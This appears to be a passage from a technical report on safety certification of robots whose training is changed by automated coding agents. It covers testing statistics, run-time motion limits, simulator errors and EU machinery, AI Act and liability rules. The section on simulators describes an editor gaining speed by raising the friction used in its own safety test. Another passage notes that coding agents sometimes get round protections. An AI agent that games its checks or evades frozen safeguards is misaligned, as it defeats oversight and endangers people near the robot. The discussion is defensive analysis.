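Physical trials limit how much faster training can speed up a robot's experiments. Suppose each experiment takes 60 minutes of training and 30 minutes of trials on hardware. Halving the training time reduces the total from 90 minutes to 60, and halving it again reduces the total to 45. Even if training took no time, each experiment would still take 30 minutes, so the agent could run experiments at most three times as fast as it did at the start. To go beyond that, it would need more robots or a way to learn more from each trial.

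## What does a changing training process mean for safety checks and certification?

Physical trials slow down an outer loop, but they also supply much of the evidence that a robot is safe. That evidence applies only to the policy that was tested. If an editor changes the reward, the friction range or the training script and runs A again, it gets a policy with different weights that nobody has tested. Even an edit that seems unrelated to safety can affect it. For example, a smaller energy penalty might lead the quadruped to swing its legs faster, which could make it more dangerous to anyone standing next to it.

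Engineers can test every new policy, check the process that produces the policies, or enforce limits on the robot whatever the policy commands.

### Testing every new policy

The rarer a policy's failures have to be, the more testing it needs. If it fails with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten attempts is a common test size in this field, but ten without a failure only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 26%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 100 hours at two minutes each. A robot that retrains every night would have to repeat all of these attempts after each retraining.

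Simulation can reduce testing time on the robot if engineers correct the simulated results with paired trials, the method described in *Physical AI*. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of 5,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 48 times in simulation and 44 times on the robot, a gap of 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 87%. The engineers need to run new paired trials after the policy is retrained.

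An automatic editor also makes any test less reliable by submitting many candidates. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe policies. If an editor submits 20 unsafe policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the test could wrongly pass only about 0.26% of unsafe policies. Li and colleagues call for checks that are "reliable enough to trust under search", and note that current studies rarely report how often their judges are wrong.

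### Checking the process that makes the policies

A sound training process could reduce the testing each policy needs. The strongest check would be a proof, such as Nguyen-Le and Matni's guarantee for domain randomization. However, a neural policy walking over rubble is far outside that guarantee's assumptions.

More practical checks look for specific faults. Before training starts, one of HARBOR's gates compares where the simulated arm should go with where it goes, which can catch a controller fault. But a gate catches only the kinds of fault its designers thought of. A process that passes every gate can still produce an unsafe policy, because training involves random choices and two runs of the same script can end in different gaits. DrEureka's safety instruction gives a weaker assurance because it shapes a reward that discourages dangerous movements but doesn't block them.

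An edit to the training process can also make earlier checks of that process out of date. Engineers can limit this by approving a set of edits in advance. For example, they might let an editor choose any friction range between 0.2 and 1.2 but require a review of any new reward term. They would still have to test policies trained under edits from across the approved set, including unusual combinations of settings.

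### Limits that apply to any policy

A separate program or circuit between the policy and the motors can block dangerous commands. In *ENPIRE*, for example, the frozen safety limits on the arms' position and movement apply to every policy, however the coding agents trained it. This suits a changing training process because the protection doesn't depend on testing the latest policy.

The limits still have to allow for the time and distance the robot needs to stop:

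stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, braking starts after 0.1 seconds and the arm slows by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 0.2 metres to stop, so engineers set a boundary 0.3 metres from the nearest place where a person can stand. If a retrained policy moves the arm at 2 metres per second, it needs 0.6 metres, and the arm can reach 0.3 metres into the person's space. The engineers have to cap the speed as well, or set the boundary for the fastest movement the motors allow.

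With correct margins and working sensors and brakes, such limits can guarantee that the arm stays within a certain space, speed or force, but not that it does its job. They also miss hazards nobody has defined in measurable terms. For example, an arm can stay within all its limits while pouring hot water on someone. Stopping a legged robot can also be dangerous. A quadruped that loses motor power on a staircase may fall on the person below, so it needs a tested way to stop safely.

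### When the simulator is both trainer and test

An error in the simulator can cause a fault in the policy and then hide it from the test. Suppose a quadruped has to stop within 0.5 metres when a person steps in front of it. If it reacts instantly and uses all the grip available, it needs

v²/(2 × friction × 9.81)

metres to stop. An engineer sets the simulated friction to 0.8, but the real floor has a friction of 0.4. Training rewards speed, so the policy learns to run at 2.80 metres per second, the fastest speed at which it can still stop in time in the simulator. The safety test uses the same simulator, so the robot passes. On the real floor it needs a full metre.

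| Friction in training and testing | Speed the policy learns | Stopping distance in the test | Stopping distance on the real floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct) | 1.98 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.8 | 2.80 m/s | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| Random, from 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.62 m/s | At most 0.50 m | 0.88 m |
| 1.0, after an editor raises it | 3.13 m/s | 0.50 m | 1.25 m |

Domain randomization helps only a little here because the true value lies outside the range. Running more simulated tests doesn't help. The last row shows that if an editor can change the friction used in the test, raising it can produce a faster robot that still passes. A search for speed will therefore favour that edit, even though it makes the real robot more dangerous.

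The same error might have done no harm without training for speed. A robot that always walks at 1.5 metres per second stops within 0.14 metres in the simulator and 0.29 metres on the real floor, so it is safe in both, but training for speed uses up that safety margin.

A separate test simulator would catch the fault if its friction value came from an independent measurement. Using different physics code isn't enough, because both simulators could still have the same wrong friction value. An engineer can easily measure friction by dragging a weighted robot foot across the floor and dividing the pulling force by the weight. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the real robot.

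### What designers keep out of the editor's reach

*ENPIRE*, SimEX and PhysEvo each protect at least one of three parts of the system: the success checks, the motion limits and the low-level interface that sends commands to the motors. Coding agents sometimes find ways around such protections, so keeping these parts on a separate computer or under a separate account is safer than telling the agent in the prompt not to change them.

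This protection also prevents the editor from repairing mistakes in the frozen parts. If a success check rejects good grasps, every later policy trains on wrong results until a person corrects the check. If the motor controller is inaccurate, an agent can only compensate for it elsewhere, as *ENPIRE*'s agents did in the pin task. A tight motion limit can also rule out the best solution. People also have to maintain all these parts, and Wang's kitchen experiment needed frequent repairs.

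### The EU's Machinery Regulation

Industrial robots sold in the European Union generally count as machinery. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will apply to them from 20 January 2027, a date that the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved from 14 January. Until then, manufacturers follow the Machinery Directive of 2006. According to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), manufacturers will have no transition period in which they can choose between the two.

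Under the Machinery Regulation, the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. For all machinery, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A robot can therefore keep learning, but only within limits that its learning can't alter, which is close to the run-time approach.

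An independent body must assess a self-evolving system if it uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A neural network that detects people and stops the robot would need this assessment, but a learned gait might not if conventional safety circuits limit the robot's speed. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learned components out of their safety functions.

It is less clear whether a network still counts as self-evolving after its weights are frozen. A recital, which explains the law's purpose, excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only carries out programmed functions. The testing company Intertek (2025) sets out a broader reading, in which a trained model still counts because its behaviour evolved during training. Both readings are plausible, because a frozen network no longer learns but nobody programmed its behaviour directly.

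### When retraining counts as a new machine

The Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which can be digital as well as physical. A change counts as substantial only if it happens after the machine is on the market or in service, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

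The table applies this definition to a quadruped that inspects factories. Its entries are interpretations of the text, and a court or authority might judge a particular case differently.

| Change after sale | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the gait every month within speeds and floor conditions covered by its risk assessment | Not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned it |
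| A customer's coding agent rewrites the reward, and the faster robot needs new guards and a changed safety control system | Substantial modification |
| The agent's new gait makes the robot fall more often, and it needs extra protection to stay stable | Substantial modification |
| The agent's new gait slightly increases a risk, but no such guards or stability measures are necessary | Not a substantial modification |

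The last row shows that a policy can become more dangerous without meeting the definition that triggers retesting. The definition works best for changes with clear physical consequences, but retraining may alter behaviour in small ways that add up over many rounds.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with systems that keep learning. As adopted, Article 43 requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment. For instance, a provider could document that a person detector will retrain on new images each month and that no update will go live below a stated accuracy.

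That exemption no longer applies directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few articles apply directly, and Article 43 isn't one of them.

The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Omnibus does not list Article 43 among the provisions the Commission must reflect. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical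 effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

In the meantime, a manufacturer that plans to retrain its robots has to rely on the Machinery Regulation's exception for changes it has "foreseen or planned". The definition doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be. A recital states that the risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates and risks from the machine's intended evolution. A vague promise that the robot will keep improving would therefore be weak support for the exception. The manufacturer would have a much stronger case if its plan listed the permitted rewards, simulator ranges and tests.

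### What ISO 10218 adds

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision has two parts, one for the robots and one for the applications and work cells that use them. The revision has more explicit requirements for how reliable safety functions must be, and it includes earlier guidance on people working close to robots.

The standard fits a changing policy fairly well because safety functions, such as a monitored speed limit, are separate from the program that performs the task, so a company can replace the program without replacing them. But a new program may change the risks of the whole work cell, for example by making the robot carry a sharp tool along a different path, so the company still has to review its risk assessment.

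Following a standard is voluntary in the EU. Under the Machinery Regulation, following one brings a legal presumption of conformity only if the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such standards covering AI were available yet under the Regulation. Until they are, manufacturers can use the corresponding AI Act standards.

### Who answers for settings that an agent chose?

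A coding agent can't be a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation, because only a natural or legal person can. If a company uses an agent to train a robot before selling it, the company is responsible for the result and for declaring that the robot meets the requirements, just as it would be if an engineer had picked the friction range.

Whoever carries out a substantial modification after the sale takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine, unless they are a non-professional modifying their own machine for their own use. On the natural reading, a factory that runs a coding agent on its robots has carried out the modification itself, even if nobody there looked at the edits. Responsibility is harder to predict if the original manufacturer supplied the agent and encouraged customers to use it, because the manufacturer may have foreseen the changes.

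These rules determine who must make the machine compliant, while liability law covers compensation for injuries. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer can also remain liable for defects caused by updates it controls. The language model's developer might share liability, but an injured person would have to link the injury to a defect in the model, and a poor choice of friction range may not prove there was one.

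It could be difficult to establish what happened, because the decisive edit may have been made on a training computer that was never part of the robot. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its installed software. Logs of safety software versions must cover five years, and data on safety-related decisions must cover one year. None of these rules clearly applies to the reward functions and simulator settings that produced a policy. Authorities can request source code when they need it to check compliance, but the Regulation defines source code as the installed software in a form that people can understand. A neural network's weights don't fit that definition, and the training script normally isn't installed on the robot. Manufacturers would therefore have to keep their own records linking each policy to its test results and to the edits and simulator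 version that produced it.
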